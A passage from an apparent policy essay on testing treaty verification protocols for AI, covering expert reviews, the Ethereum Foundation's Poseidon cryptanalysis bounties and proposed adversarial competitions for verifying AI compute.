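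Three days were enough partly because MinRoot fits into a few lines, so the participants could start attacking it on the first morning. They would spend the three days just reading a treaty scheme that combines cable taps, random challenges and a zkVM. A better plan would be to pay three or four people for several months to understand the scheme and write a simplified model, then bring in a larger group for a week. The Swiss examiners' experience suggests repeating the process, because examiners can find problems in clearer documents that they would miss in poor ones.

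Experts need more than documents and code if the protocol depends on hardware. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a treaty-monitoring approach called cut and choose, in which one side builds several devices and the other dismantles a sample of them. If a state has rigged five devices out of ten and its rival takes apart three at random, all three will be clean only one time in twelve. If the state has rigged just one, the rival will miss it seven times in ten, so the approach works much better against widespread tampering than against a single bad device in an important place.

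The client's power over the result is harder to limit. Swiss Post set the rewards for flaws in its own product, which gave it a reason to rate those flaws low, although the authorities oversaw the assessment. The Ethereum Foundation's staff, including one of MinRoot's designers, contributed to the examination, but outsiders wrote every chapter. This division seems sensible, because examiners can save weeks by questioning the people who built the system.

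For a treaty, the contract should let the examiners publish after a fixed delay, whether or not the client likes what they found. The delay could be a few months, long enough to repair the protocol but short enough that neither side can suppress the report. The examiners should also publish their failed attacks and the hours they spent.

Someone must also have a duty to act when examiners find a flaw. The Ethereum Foundation could easily abandon MinRoot because no users depended on it, and the Swiss authorities could decide which systems cantons were allowed to use. Two governments that have spent years negotiating a protocol will be tempted to respond as the NSA did to Simmons, by agreeing that the attack works in theory and calling it easy to prevent. To guard against this, they could agree in advance to stop using the protocol as evidence once a flaw is confirmed, and to rely on inspections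 or other checks until the examiners have approved a repair.

### Examiners who think like the client

Hired reviewers tend to share their client's assumptions. A client usually hires people whose work it knows and gives them a description of the system that reflects the client's view of what could go wrong. If the description of a voting system focuses on keeping hackers out, the reviewers will probably spend their time trying to break in.

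Rival states can get around this by each appointing its own examiners. The state that hosts the equipment worries about leaks and the state that checks it worries about forgery, so their two teams ought to look for more kinds of flaw than one team would. Each government could rely on its own team's report and treat the other's as a supplement. Simmons applied a similar idea to the equipment itself in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, where he proposed linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a precedent within a single country, where competing agencies made hostile attempts to defeat the controls on nuclear weapons.

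This is a good reply, but experts with a motive to look for a flaw may still miss it. The hidden channel in the missile protocol would have hurt the United States, so the American experts had every reason to look for it, yet they approved the protocol.

Two teams may also miss the same flaws because they have the same training. If each team has a 70 percent chance of finding a given flaw, and those chances are independent, both miss it 9 percent of the time. But if one flaw in five is of a kind that neither team would think of, and each still finds 70 percent overall, both miss 21 percent of flaws. American and Chinese cryptographers read the same papers, so 21 percent may be the closer estimate. A state could lower that rate by appointing people from different fields, such as someone who trains transformers and someone who breaks proof systems.

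Extra reviewers can also make each other careless. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours after loading them onto a plane by mistake. Several groups were supposed to check the missiles, and each skipped the check or did it badly. To avoid this, the two teams could work separately and exchange their reports on an agreed day, so that neither can rely on the other's work.

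A state's examiners might find a flaw and report it only to their own government. Each side could discourage this by planting flaws in the copy of the protocol it gives the other side's team. The team cannot easily tell a planted flaw from a real one, so hiding any flaw is risky. If the team finds four flaws, three of them planted, and hides one at random, the other side has a three in four chance of noticing. But this works only on examiners who have not seen the original design, and a government that helped negotiate the protocol will have that design. It is safer for each state to appoint academics who have the right to publish and a reputation to lose, and to let third countries appoint examiners as well. An open bounty would also reach people whom no government would think to appoint, as nobody had thought to appoint Simmons.

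## Bounties and research grants

A sponsor who offers a bounty doesn't have to guess who the right expert is, because anyone can try and only results earn money. Software companies have run bug bounties for years. A large program contains many bugs, so a company can pay a modest sum for each one, and people keep looking in the hope of another payment.

A cryptographic design may have one serious flaw or none, and a full break may never come. Suppose a sponsor offers $500,000 for a full break, and a researcher puts her chance of success at one in 10,000. Her expected winnings are $50, which would pay for half an hour's work at $100 an hour. While the prize is unclaimed, the sponsor can't tell whether a hundred people have tried to win it or nobody has.

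Sponsors publish challenge instances, which are deliberately weakened versions of the design, with prizes that rise with the difficulty. A researcher may have an even chance of winning $4,000 for an easy instance, which justifies 20 hours of work. Each prize claimed also shows the sponsor which instances attacks can now break. *The Case for SIKE* (Costello, 2021) urged the designers of other schemes to publish similar instances.

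Claims on such a ladder are easier to judge than bug reports. Swiss Post itself decided what each finding about its voting system was worth. A claim against a weakened hash function is a list of numbers, and anyone can check it by running the function on those numbers and seeing whether the output has the required form.

*Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) lists four conditions for public scrutiny: a clear and narrow problem, open specifications and test data, an incentive, and years of time. Money supplies the incentive, and writing a ladder of bounties forces the sponsor to define a narrow problem. But money can't shorten the years that scrutiny takes, so a government that wants to rely on a protocol in 2030 should open its bounty long before the negotiators finish.

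### A hash function with few attackers

Poseidon is a hash function that Khovratovich and four other cryptographers published in 2019 for use in zero-knowledge proofs. Many proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime, while SHA-256, the standard hash function, manipulates individual bits. So proving one run of a function like SHA-256 can take tens of thousands of elementary constraints, compared with hundreds for Poseidon, according to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026).

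Poseidon works on a short list of numbers, often 16. In each round it adds constants, raises numbers to a small power such as the third or fifth, and mixes the list by multiplying it by a matrix. Full rounds apply the power to every number, while the partial rounds in the middle take less computation because they apply it to only one.

This simplicity also helps attackers. Each output is a polynomial in the inputs, and its degree triples with every round of cubing, so after ten rounds it is 3^10, or 59,049. An attacker who can solve the resulting equations can break the function. The designers rely on having enough rounds to make that impossible in practice.

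Few people had tried to break these hash functions. Khovratovich's earlier talk, *Algebraic Hashes Initiative*, listed 13 of them from 2016 to 2023 and noted that they had no official standards and had received relatively little scrutiny compared with AES. Conferences also often rejected the incremental papers that would have added to that scrutiny. The new functions need different attacks from the older ones, so AES specialists could not simply switch to analysing them.

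The Ethereum Foundation had already tried a ladder of prizes on a smaller scale. Its *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* (2021) offered up to $200,000, in prizes of $4,000 to $26,000, for attacks on weakened versions of four functions, including Poseidon. Attackers broke the initial parameters of two of the four and the Foundation had to replace them, which shows how hard it is to choose the right difficulty when nobody knows how good the attacks are.

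In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation started a larger programme for Poseidon alone. The launch notice, *Cryptanalysis Bounties and Research Grants* (2024), announced a total of $500,000 for bounties for attacks on weakened versions, awards for papers on theoretical attacks, and grants to investigate gaps in the existing analysis.

### What the Foundation announced and what attackers claimed

By May 2026 the announced budgets had grown to more than $1.5 million, but known claims came to less than a tenth of that.

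| Part of the programme | Announced | Known claims by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties, 2025 | $130,000 | About $85,000 |
| Collision prize | $992,000 | $32,000 |
| Bounties, 2026 | $150,000 | $6,000, and $10,000 awaiting confirmation |
| Awards for attack papers, 2026 | $90,000 | None reported |
| Short-term grants, 2026 | Up to $160,000 | Not applicable |

The claims that Khovratovich lists for 2025 add up to $69,000. But Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) report in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* that the Foundation also confirmed their solutions to two instances missing from his list, which would add $16,000 at the usual rates. Khovratovich had an AI model generate his slides, which may explain the omission. When the 2025 bounties closed on 1 December, $40,000 in prizes remained unclaimed.

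Ivezic notes that the Foundation has published no total cost for the programme. Its quarterly lists name the grants it awarded but not their amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate the total.

Nearly two thirds of the announced money was for the collision prize. To win it, an attacker must find two inputs whose Poseidon outputs agree in their first few numbers. The prize doubles with each additional matching number, from $32,000 for three to $512,000 for seven. Someone claimed the $32,000 prize on 6 April 2026.

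That claim may not have required any insight into Poseidon. Each number has about 31 bits, so an attacker who tries random inputs expects to match q numbers after roughly 2^(31q/2) hashes. Matching three numbers takes about 100 trillion hashes, which a few rented machines can compute. Matching four takes about 46,000 times as many, for twice the prize money. Brute force would cost far more than the $64,000 prize pays, so that prize is much better evidence about Poseidon than the $32,000 one.

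### First claims and the end of Poseidon2

The first claim arrived on 29 November 2024, the day after the launch notice, and attackers had won at least five prizes by the end of the year. For most of the instances, attackers had to solve a CICO ("constrained input, constrained output") problem, which means finding an input with zeros in certain positions that produces an output with zeros in the same positions.

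Bak, Bariant and colleagues won seven of the prizes and describe their method in *Solving CICO-2 bounty instances of Poseidon* (2025). Their hardest equations had two unknowns, and they used an algebraic tool called a resultant to combine two equations into one with a single unknown. The Foundation had based its estimates on Gröbner bases, a more general method for solving systems of equations that was much slower here.

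The Foundation's estimates were badly wrong in both directions. It had expected an attack on one instance to take about 2^37 operations, but Bak and colleagues needed about 2^19 and finished in 0.31 seconds. It had expected an attack on another to take 2^31 operations, but theirs took about 2^43 and ran for eight hours. Both instances carried a $4,000 prize.

The most important result was an attack called round-skipping. In the simplest version, the attacker chooses inputs so that after the first round every number that still varies is a multiple of the same (x + c)^5. Treating (x + c)^5 as a new unknown divides the degree of the equations by five, as if the function had one round fewer. A good mixing matrix makes this hard to repeat because it spreads a change in a few numbers to almost all the others.

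Poseidon2, a faster version from 2023, uses a matrix that takes less computation and is built from blocks of four rows and columns. *Round skips for Poseidon* (Rodríguez García, 2026) shows that if an attacker adds four values X to one block of numbers and subtracts them from another, the matrix turns these changes into MX and −MX, where M is the small matrix inside each block, and leaves the other blocks unchanged. With suitable constants, the same pattern still holds after the fifth power, so the attacker can skip another round. Khovratovich puts the gain at about one full round for every four numbers in the list.

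*Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, February 2026) presented the full attack. It reduced the work needed for the best algebraic collision attack on one recommended version of Poseidon2 by a factor of 2^106. That version still met its claimed security level because the designers had left a large margin. The Foundation moved its 2026 bounties to the original Poseidon, now called Poseidon1, whose matrix mixes more thoroughly. Khovratovich has an informal proof that this method cannot skip four rounds of Poseidon1, but whether it can skip three is still open.

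Khovratovich dates the decision about Poseidon2 to a private meeting in October 2025, four months before the paper. The Foundation either already knew about the attack or had other reasons for doubt. Either way, the sponsor had reason to doubt Poseidon2 before the public did, which would be a problem if the sponsor were one side of a treaty.

### Whether the money caused the attack

The public record doesn't establish that the programme funded Merz and Rodríguez García in advance. If it paid them to look for the attack, that is strong evidence that money can produce cryptanalysis, but the programme deserves much less credit if they would have found the attack anyway.

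The Ethereum Foundation (2025) listed several Poseidon projects among its grants for the second quarter of 2025, but none on round-skipping. Its list for the fourth quarter also had none (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Its list for the first quarter of 2026, when the paper appeared, includes a grant for "Improved Round-Skipping for Poseidon(2)(b)" (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). The list names no recipient, but the grant seems to be for follow-up work, since its description mentions extending attacks to new parameter sets. By May, Khovratovich had also listed a grant for ETH Zurich, where both authors have worked, to study the remaining three-round question.

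The two researchers may have developed the attack to win a bounty, but the bounty lists do not confirm this. Rodríguez García demonstrates the attack on the largest Poseidon2 instance in the 2025 programme, which was solved on 5 November 2025 for $15,000. The Foundation's list for early 2026 also includes an award for that instance, but neither list names the recipient.

The earlier bounties have a clearer connection. Bak and colleagues say that attackers used a one-round version of the skipping trick in the Foundation's first set of challenges. Rodríguez García traces the trick to a 2022 paper and builds on it. A modest prize on a weakened hash function therefore seems to have helped produce an idea that, four years later, led Ethereum to drop Poseidon2 from its plans.

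According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Castryck and Decru found their attack on SIKE by accident, after Decru had tried to build on the scheme. The attack also won them the $50,000 offered in Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021).

Poseidon's fame may also have attracted cryptanalysts. Many Ethereum applications already used it, and the Foundation was considering it for Ethereum's core, so an attack was worth publishing whether or not it earned money. At least eight papers analysing Poseidon or its variants have appeared since the launch, compared with one clear attack paper by outsiders across the six schemes for checking AI inference described earlier. Poseidon had more money, more deployment and a better-defined problem, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

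### Estimates that did not settle

After almost two years, nobody had published a practical break of any recommended version of Poseidon. Researchers still disagreed about how close they were.

In *Breaking Poseidon Challenges with Graeffe Transforms*, Zhao and Ding (2025) solved instances worth $20,000 with a method about 8,000 times as fast as existing attacks. They nevertheless became more confident in Poseidon. Most of the work their computers did was moving data in and out of memory, which the usual estimates leave out, so they concluded that the security margin against this kind of attack was much larger than expected.

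*How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of attack. For one weakened version of Poseidon, the standard formula gives about 2^560 operations for the most computationally demanding step, and the paper reduced this to about 2^121. That is still far beyond any computer, but a formula that is wrong by a factor of 2^439 is of little use for choosing the number of rounds.

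Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger (2025), two of whom helped to design Poseidon, found inaccuracies in its original security evaluation that may have led to the wrong number of rounds. According to Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”*, a team with a Foundation grant found no weakness in the versions that matter most in practice, but found that some others were weaker than earlier analysis had predicted. In June 2026, *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) introduced a technique that cancels the highest-degree terms in the equations, but it did not break the recommended versions either.

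The Poseidon programme suggests that funding can buy a sponsor only limited confidence. Poseidon is far simpler than any AI verification protocol, and the programme had generous prizes and a group of specialists who knew the relevant algebra. It found a serious weakness in Poseidon2 and no break of Poseidon1, but it did not produce an agreed estimate of how much work a full attack would take.

### Larger rewards and more attackers

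The size of the reward seems to have had little influence on which Poseidon prizes people won. Three of the 2025 prizes were worth $15,000 each, but attackers claimed only one. The difference was that round-skipping worked well against the matrix used in that one. Attackers apparently chose targets that suited their existing techniques, and a larger prize would not have given them new ones.

The Swiss voting test suggests the same about participation. Its rewards drew thousands of people, but a few volunteers found the serious flaws by reading the code.

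Bak and colleagues' seven prizes would be worth $46,000 at the listed rates, or about $9,000 for each of the five researchers. That is good pay for a few weeks of work, but it would not cover the years it takes to learn the subject. One of the five, Augustin Bariant, had already co-written a 2022 paper on algebraic attacks. In *Breaking Poseidon with Graeffe*, Sanso (2025) credits that paper with an earlier version of the method. The bounty probably persuaded existing experts to work on Poseidon, and AI verification has few such experts.

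Prizes for the first solution also waste effort. Bak and colleagues ran their eight-hour attack, then learned that another team had already claimed the money. Sanso and a colleague independently developed the same fast method as Zhao and Ding, and the four later merged their work. Some repetition is a useful check, but competitors have a reason to hide their progress from one another until they can claim the prize.

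Grants solve some of these problems, because they pay for the work whether or not it succeeds. Under the Ethereum Foundation's *Poseidon Short Term Grants* (2026), researchers spend three to six months on a question the Foundation has chosen and must make their results public. Poseidon's designers cannot apply. Each grant is worth between $20,000 and $40,000. If recipients worked full time, at 160 hours a month, they would earn about $42 an hour, and the full $160,000 would buy around 3,800 expert-hours. A three-day meeting of 20 experts would provide 480 expert-hours for the same money, at the rates assumed earlier.

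In the worked example from the section on hidden flaws, 3,800 hours of searching without finding a break would lower the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 4 percent. That assumes every hour is equally effective, which is probably untrue if the grants go to beginners. But a beginner who spends six months on a protocol may become one of the few people able to compete for its bounties later.

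One weakness of grants is that the sponsor chooses the questions. Khovratovich, one of Poseidon's designers, helps run the Poseidon programme, but the designers take no part in decisions on grants and bounties, and five outside advisers sit on a board. A treaty programme would need at least that much separation, since both governments might have reasons to steer researchers away from certain questions.

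### A ladder for spot-checked inference

FlashProve-Next, Song's spot-checking scheme, is a good candidate for a ladder because the sponsor can weaken it by taking fewer samples than the usual 105 from each of three pools. If half the computation in a pool is bad, a cheater passes k checks on that pool about once in 2^k attempts.

The sponsor would run all the prizes suggested below on a small, openly published model so that attackers don't need a data centre.

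| What the sponsor weakens | What the attacker must produce | How the sponsor checks it | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the statement out of the Fiat–Shamir hash | An accepted proof of a false answer | Runs the verifier and the model | $2,000 |
| Takes 55 samples per pool | An accepted proof with half of one pool bad | Recomputes every step and counts the errors | $10,000 |
| Takes 75 samples per pool | The same | The same | $50,000 |
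| Only the size of the model | A program that does far less computing than declared | Runs it on new prompts and counts operations | $5,000 for each ten percentage points saved beyond half |
| Nothing, and uses a full-size model | An accepted proof of a false answer | Runs the verifier and the model | $500,000 |

The $2,000 instance contains a known flaw, which Trail of Bits named Frozen Heart, to test whether anyone competent is paying attention. If nobody claims this easy prize within a few months, the sponsor knows that the unclaimed larger prizes are no evidence of security.

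With 55 samples, brute force takes about 2^55 attempts. If a rented processor can test a billion a second for $2 an hour (figures made up for illustration), this costs about $20,000, twice the prize. Anyone who makes a profit must have found a better method, and the sponsor wants to know whether one exists. At 75 samples, brute force would cost about $21 billion.

The fourth prize covers cheats that leave the proof system intact. Attackers may choose the model's weights, as a dishonest provider could, so attacks that use a hollow model are eligible. The sponsor picks the prompts after receiving the program, so attackers can't prepare answers in advance. Song already describes one such cheat with large savings, so someone would probably claim much of this money quickly. The payout would be worthwhile for a government considering using the scheme to count computing, since Song did not design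 it for that purpose.

Khovratovich's 2026 bounties are also partly open-ended. Two of the challenges rank the best results instead of setting a fixed target, and attackers can improve on each other's records. When a computer can check a claim, rejecting a false one also takes little effort, which helps if AI models start submitting many plausible but false reports.

Winners should publish their method within a month, as the Foundation required in 2021, along with the hours they worked and the ideas that failed. To reduce the effort wasted when teams race for a prize, the sponsor could split it among teams that submit independent solutions within a few weeks of each other. A separate fund of perhaps $50,000 could pay for good reports of failed attacks. If the treaty also requires the protocol to keep the model's weights secret, the ladder should also include a prize for extracting a secret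 that the sponsor has hidden in the weights.

### Prizes for the wrong problem

Attackers work on what the sponsor pays for, and a weakened version of a function may differ in important ways from the one people would use. Bak and colleagues won many prizes with an attack on weakened versions, but they estimated that it would need about 2^105 operations against one full-strength version of Poseidon2, while brute force would take 2^62.

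The opposite mistake, overestimating a hash function's security, is more dangerous. Designers had judged many hash functions of this type by how hard the CICO problem was, and the 2025 bounties did the same. Merz and Rodríguez García found cases in which inverting the hash function was easier than solving the matching CICO problem. A sponsor who saw only that nobody had solved a CICO instance could have made this mistake.

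The programme also left some questions almost untouched. In May 2026 Khovratovich described Poseidon's security in Fiat–Shamir proofs as largely unexplored, although such proofs are one of its main uses and the one most relevant to AI verification. A question this broad is hard to turn into a prize with a clear winning answer. The Foundation instead funded work on it through grants, including one in 2025 to three researchers to study proofs that rely on weakened versions of Poseidon.

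Results from small AI models could mislead a sponsor in a similar way. A cheat has little room to skip work in a six-layer model without changing the answers but may have a lot in an 80-layer model, so a low score on the fourth prize in the ladder would not show that large models are safe. The sponsor should repeat that test on a larger model every year and pay for the attackers' computing time.

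### A state that outbids the prize

No public sponsor can match what a secret flaw may be worth to a government. Suppose a state would gain $10 million a year from being able to cheat undetected. In the worked example, after 500 hours of review without finding a flaw, public reviewers spending 100 hours a year would need another 15 years on average to find it. The secret is then worth about $150 million to the state, ignoring interest, which is 300 times a $500,000 prize.

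The prize can still reduce what the state is willing to pay. If it raises public effort to 2,000 hours a year, the flaw stays secret for nine months on average and is worth about $7.5 million to the state. That is still 15 times the prize, but the state has to find a willing seller, trust that nobody else has bought the same flaw, and prepare to cheat before the flaw becomes public. Many academics would also refuse to sell at any price, partly because they could never publish the work.

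A state with its own cryptanalysts doesn't need to buy attacks. Some of these cryptanalysts also do public research. Antoine Bak, for example, whose affiliations include the French defence procurement agency, published the attacks that won his team its prizes. Against such a state, a bounty helps mainly by making it more likely that someone else finds the same flaw.

### When nobody claims the prize

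An unclaimed prize is easy to advertise as proof of security, but the sponsor often doesn't know whether anyone capable tried to win it.

Suppose a protocol has a 50 percent chance of containing a flaw, and serious attackers would find it nine times in ten. If there is a 90 percent chance that such attackers tried, an unclaimed prize lowers the chance of a flaw to 16 percent. If there is only a 20 percent chance that they tried, the chance of a flaw falls only to 45 percent, so the sponsor has learned almost nothing. The Poseidon programme's $40,000 of unclaimed prizes is fairly good evidence that the instances concerned are hard to break, because people had claimed the prizes for easier instances and published their methods. An isolated prize for a full break provides no such evidence that serious attackers tried.

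A lack of reported attacks also stops being useful evidence of security when the sponsor loses interest. The collision prize was supposed to run until January 2029, but the Ethereum Foundation paused it on 1 August 2026, twelve days before one of its researchers announced that Ethereum would drop Poseidon. Anyone who had spent months on the $64,000 prize lost the chance to win it. The Foundation's *Funded Projects* does include a new grant for studying Gröbner basis attacks on Poseidon in the last quarter of 2026, so some work continues. Governments that want people to spend years attacking a treaty protocol could deposit the prize money with a neutral third party for a fixed term, so that none of them can withdraw it when relations or plans change.

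## A dedicated competition

A bounty pays people to attack an existing design. A cryptographic competition also asks them to submit their own designs, which gives each team a reason to look for flaws in the other entries. The American government held the first one in the 1970s to choose the cipher DES. Several organisations have proposed contests for AI verification.

### How a competition attracts attackers

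*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) describes NIST's competitions since AES as open and lasting several years. The organiser publishes a call with the requirements for a design and the criteria for comparing entries. Teams submit full specifications, and anyone may attack any entry. After each round, the organiser drops the broken entries and some that seem too slow. In the AES competition, NIST narrowed 15 submissions to five finalists and then chose Rijndael, now called AES.

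The call can draw experts to a neglected problem. The slides *The Password Hashing Competition* discuss scrypt, a password-storage function that needs a lot of memory so that thieves can't test guesses cheaply on special hardware. After cryptocurrencies such as Litecoin adopted it, anyone could soon buy a mining chip on eBay that computed it tens of millions of times a second. The slides propose a competition to bring the problem to cryptographers' attention.

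The rounds then concentrate that attention. According to the DNS Research Federation, NIST's call for post-quantum designs drew 82 submissions, far too many for anyone to study closely. Cryptanalysts can deal with the weakest entries quickly and spend their time on those that advance.

The winner of a cryptographic competition becomes a standard, so anyone who breaks a finalist stops a bad design from reaching a very large number of people. Bernstein's survey of these competitions cites an estimate that AES, which won one of them, produced $250 billion in economic benefits between 1996 and 2017. The losing entries are also useful, and *CryptanalysisBench*, which tests whether AI models can do cryptanalysis, takes most of its problems from them.

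### A winner with few users

Becoming the standard would be worth much less in AI verification, because the winner's only important users might be two governments. The teams would still be rivals, since each gains by eliminating a competitor as long as winning is worth something.

Attackers would still earn some academic credit, and an organiser can add to it. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026 on a different AI problem, offered every team that submitted an entry a share in the authorship of the final paper. The top teams were to appear as named authors and present their methods at a workshop. A verification contest could make the same offer to attackers, including those whose attacks failed.

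Entrants cannot count on the winning design being deployed unless somebody promises it in advance. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify. If the consortium promised to install the winning design there, the winner would have at least one user. Two governments could go further and agree, before the call for submissions, to each test the winner in a working facility.

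Prize money alone may not attract enough entrants to an open contest. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) reports on contests in 2015 and 2016 in which teams wrote software to a specification and then attacked each other's programs. The contests drew 156 teams, most of which both wrote and attacked programs, but many came from an online cybersecurity course that used the contest as its final project. The organisers also opened one problem to university students across the United States, but so few took part that the organisers merged the two contests halfway through.

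### What participants say

*Competing for Attention*, a 2025 paper at the computer security conference CCS, is the best evidence on how participants see competitions. It reports interviews with 20 experienced participants about their experiences, the impact of the competitions, what that impact depended on and how to improve future ones. Participants said that competitions focused research and motivated people to do it. They also thought that scrutiny and collaboration within the community led people to trust the schemes that survived.

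They considered it critical that the organiser be transparent, fair and trustworthy. The researchers recommend involving industry substantially and moderating the official discussion channels more firmly, because bad behaviour there can put off potential contributors.

These are the impressions of experienced participants. People who stayed away, or left after one unpleasant argument, were unlikely to be in the sample. A sense of shared focus also doesn't measure how many hours people spent attacking each entry. But participants are the right people to ask about fairness, and their answer matters more in a small field, because if five people out of 50 quit over a quarrel, the field loses a tenth of its members.

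Even an organiser as experienced as NIST gets into arguments about accuracy. In *Classic McEliece*, a message to NIST's public mailing list, Bernstein (2025) asked the agency to correct a report on several encryption schemes, including Classic McEliece, which he had helped design. He said the report contained errors, including a cost figure for Classic McEliece that was four times too high. Because NIST had published its reasoning, he could dispute it in public and others could check who was right.

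### Whether competitions reduce risk

Bernstein also organised CAESAR, a competition announced in 2013 to find ciphers that protect a message against both reading and tampering. He doesn't oppose competitions, and says he can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without one. But he found surprisingly little research on whether the usual procedures reduce risk, and he gives several reasons to doubt that they reduce it much.

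A competition attracts cryptanalysts, but it also adds designs for them to analyse. Bernstein therefore thinks it is far from clear that an entry gets more analysis per year than a design outside a competition. Having everyone work on one topic at once may lead to breakthroughs or waste time on duplicated work.

Narrowing the field helps only if the last round is long enough. After NIST chose the five AES finalists, it took comments for nine months and announced the winner five months later. NESSIE, a European cryptography project, complained that very little effort had gone into evaluating the finalists' security compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES. At 1,600 hours a year, 17 person-years is about 27,000 expert-hours.

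Competitions can miss attacks. eSTREAM, a European competition for fast ciphers, selected eight and removed one, F-FCSR, five months later because researchers had broken it. More recently, HAWK, a signature scheme, survived two rounds of a NIST competition before an AI model found an attack. In the AES competition, NIST wrongly accepted that Rijndael was not vulnerable to attackers who measure how long encryption takes. Such attacks still cause trouble for AES today. They work however many rounds the cipher has, so its safety margin does not protect against them.

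Bernstein uses a simple model to estimate the remaining risk. Let p(36) be the share of designs that someone publicly breaks within 36 months, and p(∞) the share that someone will eventually break. If the organiser picks a winner at random from those still unbroken after 36 months, the chance that it is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

In his example, people break 100 out of 1,000 designs in the first three years and ten more in the following twelve. The winner is then breakable with a probability of at least 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 percent, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. Ciphers are a mature subject, and AI verification would probably do worse. If 60 percent of the entries were breakable and three years of attacks exposed two thirds of those, the winner would be breakable one time in three. (Those inputs are invented.)

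Bernstein argues at greatest length that a contest that rewards speed tends to favour designs that attackers can nearly break, because a weaker design is faster, other things being equal. He estimates that Rijndael needs eight rounds to reach the standard security level and uses ten, while Serpent, generally considered the runner-up for AES, needs 12 and uses 32. NIST criticised Serpent only for its performance. Designers noticed this and have avoided large safety margins since.

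This pressure would be much stronger in AI verification, where proving an answer can take 72 times as much computation as producing it. Suppose one entry takes 105 samples from a computation and another takes 60. The second will look better until somebody finds an attack that makes 60 too few. The organiser should fix the soundness error in the call, require twice as many checks as the best known attack makes necessary, and only then compare speeds. Bernstein imagines a similar rule for ciphers, with twice as many rounds as a design seems to need. He expects cryptographers to resist it because they would have fewer breaks to publish.

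### The proposals

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST could red-team verification technology. Each would find different things, because a company knows its own chips and an agency knows how to defeat a rival government. A contest would also produce results that other countries can read.

IFP has a more detailed proposal, in which a consortium co-led by industry and CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, would offer two kinds of prize funded by philanthropists. Existing law lets federal agencies run prize competitions and have a non-profit administer them.

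The simpler kind of prize is for problems with a clear goal. One prize would go to whoever could work out from measurements such as power draw and temperature whether a data centre was training a model or running one. Another would reward faster cryptographic proofs. The organiser would specify the problem and pay whoever solved it, without supplying hardware or money up front.

For the first of these, IFP wants the prize to go to methods that resist tampering, noting that telling training from ordinary use may be trivial when the operator isn't hiding anything. An organiser can judge that resistance only if other people are trying to fool the methods, so the competition has to pay for ways to disguise training as well as ways to detect it. For the second, IFP's precedent is ZPrize, an industry competition that paid out more than $4 million for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. Average speedups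 ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times.

IFP's more ambitious idea is an adversarial grand challenge, which would run as follows:

1. The consortium asks governments and AI companies what kinds of agreement they might want.
2. It invites teams to enter. These could be national AI institutes, companies or others.
3. Each team submits a verification system. A panel of judges and experts looks for weaknesses on paper and selects the best.
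4. Each selected team gets full control of a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and runs real AI work on it.
5. The teams enter into a series of mock agreements, for example that they may run models but not train new ones.
6. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without the others catching them, and to teams that prove another team broke one.

The paper review in the third step matters because a live exercise misses some weaknesses, such as the possibility of defeating a system by blackmailing an employee, which no contestant would demonstrate. The prizes in the last step make the competition a much better test than a demonstration by the designers, because they reward people for cheating successfully.

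However, two teams could agree that one will cheat clumsily and the other will expose it, and then share the prize. The organiser could prevent this by giving every team the same stake at the start and paying for each exposure out of the cheating team's stake. A team that makes a false accusation should also lose money, because a real verification system that accused honest states would not last long.

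Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a now-closed call for work on monitoring AI chips, describes three formats for adversarial testing. A funder can pay a dedicated team to attack a mechanism, run a closed competition that gives vetted teams significant time and resources, or run a competition open to anyone. Longview was willing to fund any of these, and thought the ideal applicant might be an experienced team that made its own attacks and also ran several competitions over time. For devices that limit how fast data can leave a machine, it suggested contests between teams that build the devices and teams that try to break them.

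Longview also wanted the testing to persuade observers without technical expertise. Contests have an advantage here because a minister who can't follow a soundness proof can understand that eight well-funded teams tried to cheat and the inspectors caught them all.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have launched a contest of this kind, though IFP mentions that the company Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea of a grand challenge. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described those working on the technology as "a small group of engineers". In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's overview from 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. A full competition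 would not make the tools ready quickly, since CAESAR, which Bernstein planned to take five years, took six.

### Deciding what counts as a break

Entries to the AES competition all did the same job, so people could compare them directly. In an AI verification competition, one team might submit a zero-knowledge proof and another a power meter with tamper-resistant seals. No single score would be fair to both, and few cryptanalysts could attack both.

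Bernstein and his colleagues considered making secure sessions, which protect a complete conversation between two computers, the subject of CAESAR. Sessions are closer to what users need, but people worried that they were too big a jump and would need too much new analysis, so the group settled for authenticated ciphers, which are one component of a session. The same reasoning would favour starting with proofs of inference or the recomputation of training steps, and leaving complete treaty schemes for a later contest.

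But a narrow contest can miss flaws such as the hollow model, which involves no forged proof. An organiser could run separate tracks for proofs, recomputation and sensors, each with its own measure of success, plus an open track where an attacker wins by violating the mock agreement in any way that passes all the checks.

A few rounds of mock cheating prove little about methods that rely on statistics. If a system catches ten cheats out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that limit down to 5 percent. Both limits hold only if future cheats resemble those in the contest. A grand challenge with a handful of teams is better suited to finding ways to cheat than to measuring how often cheating succeeds.

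### Getting hardware to the attackers

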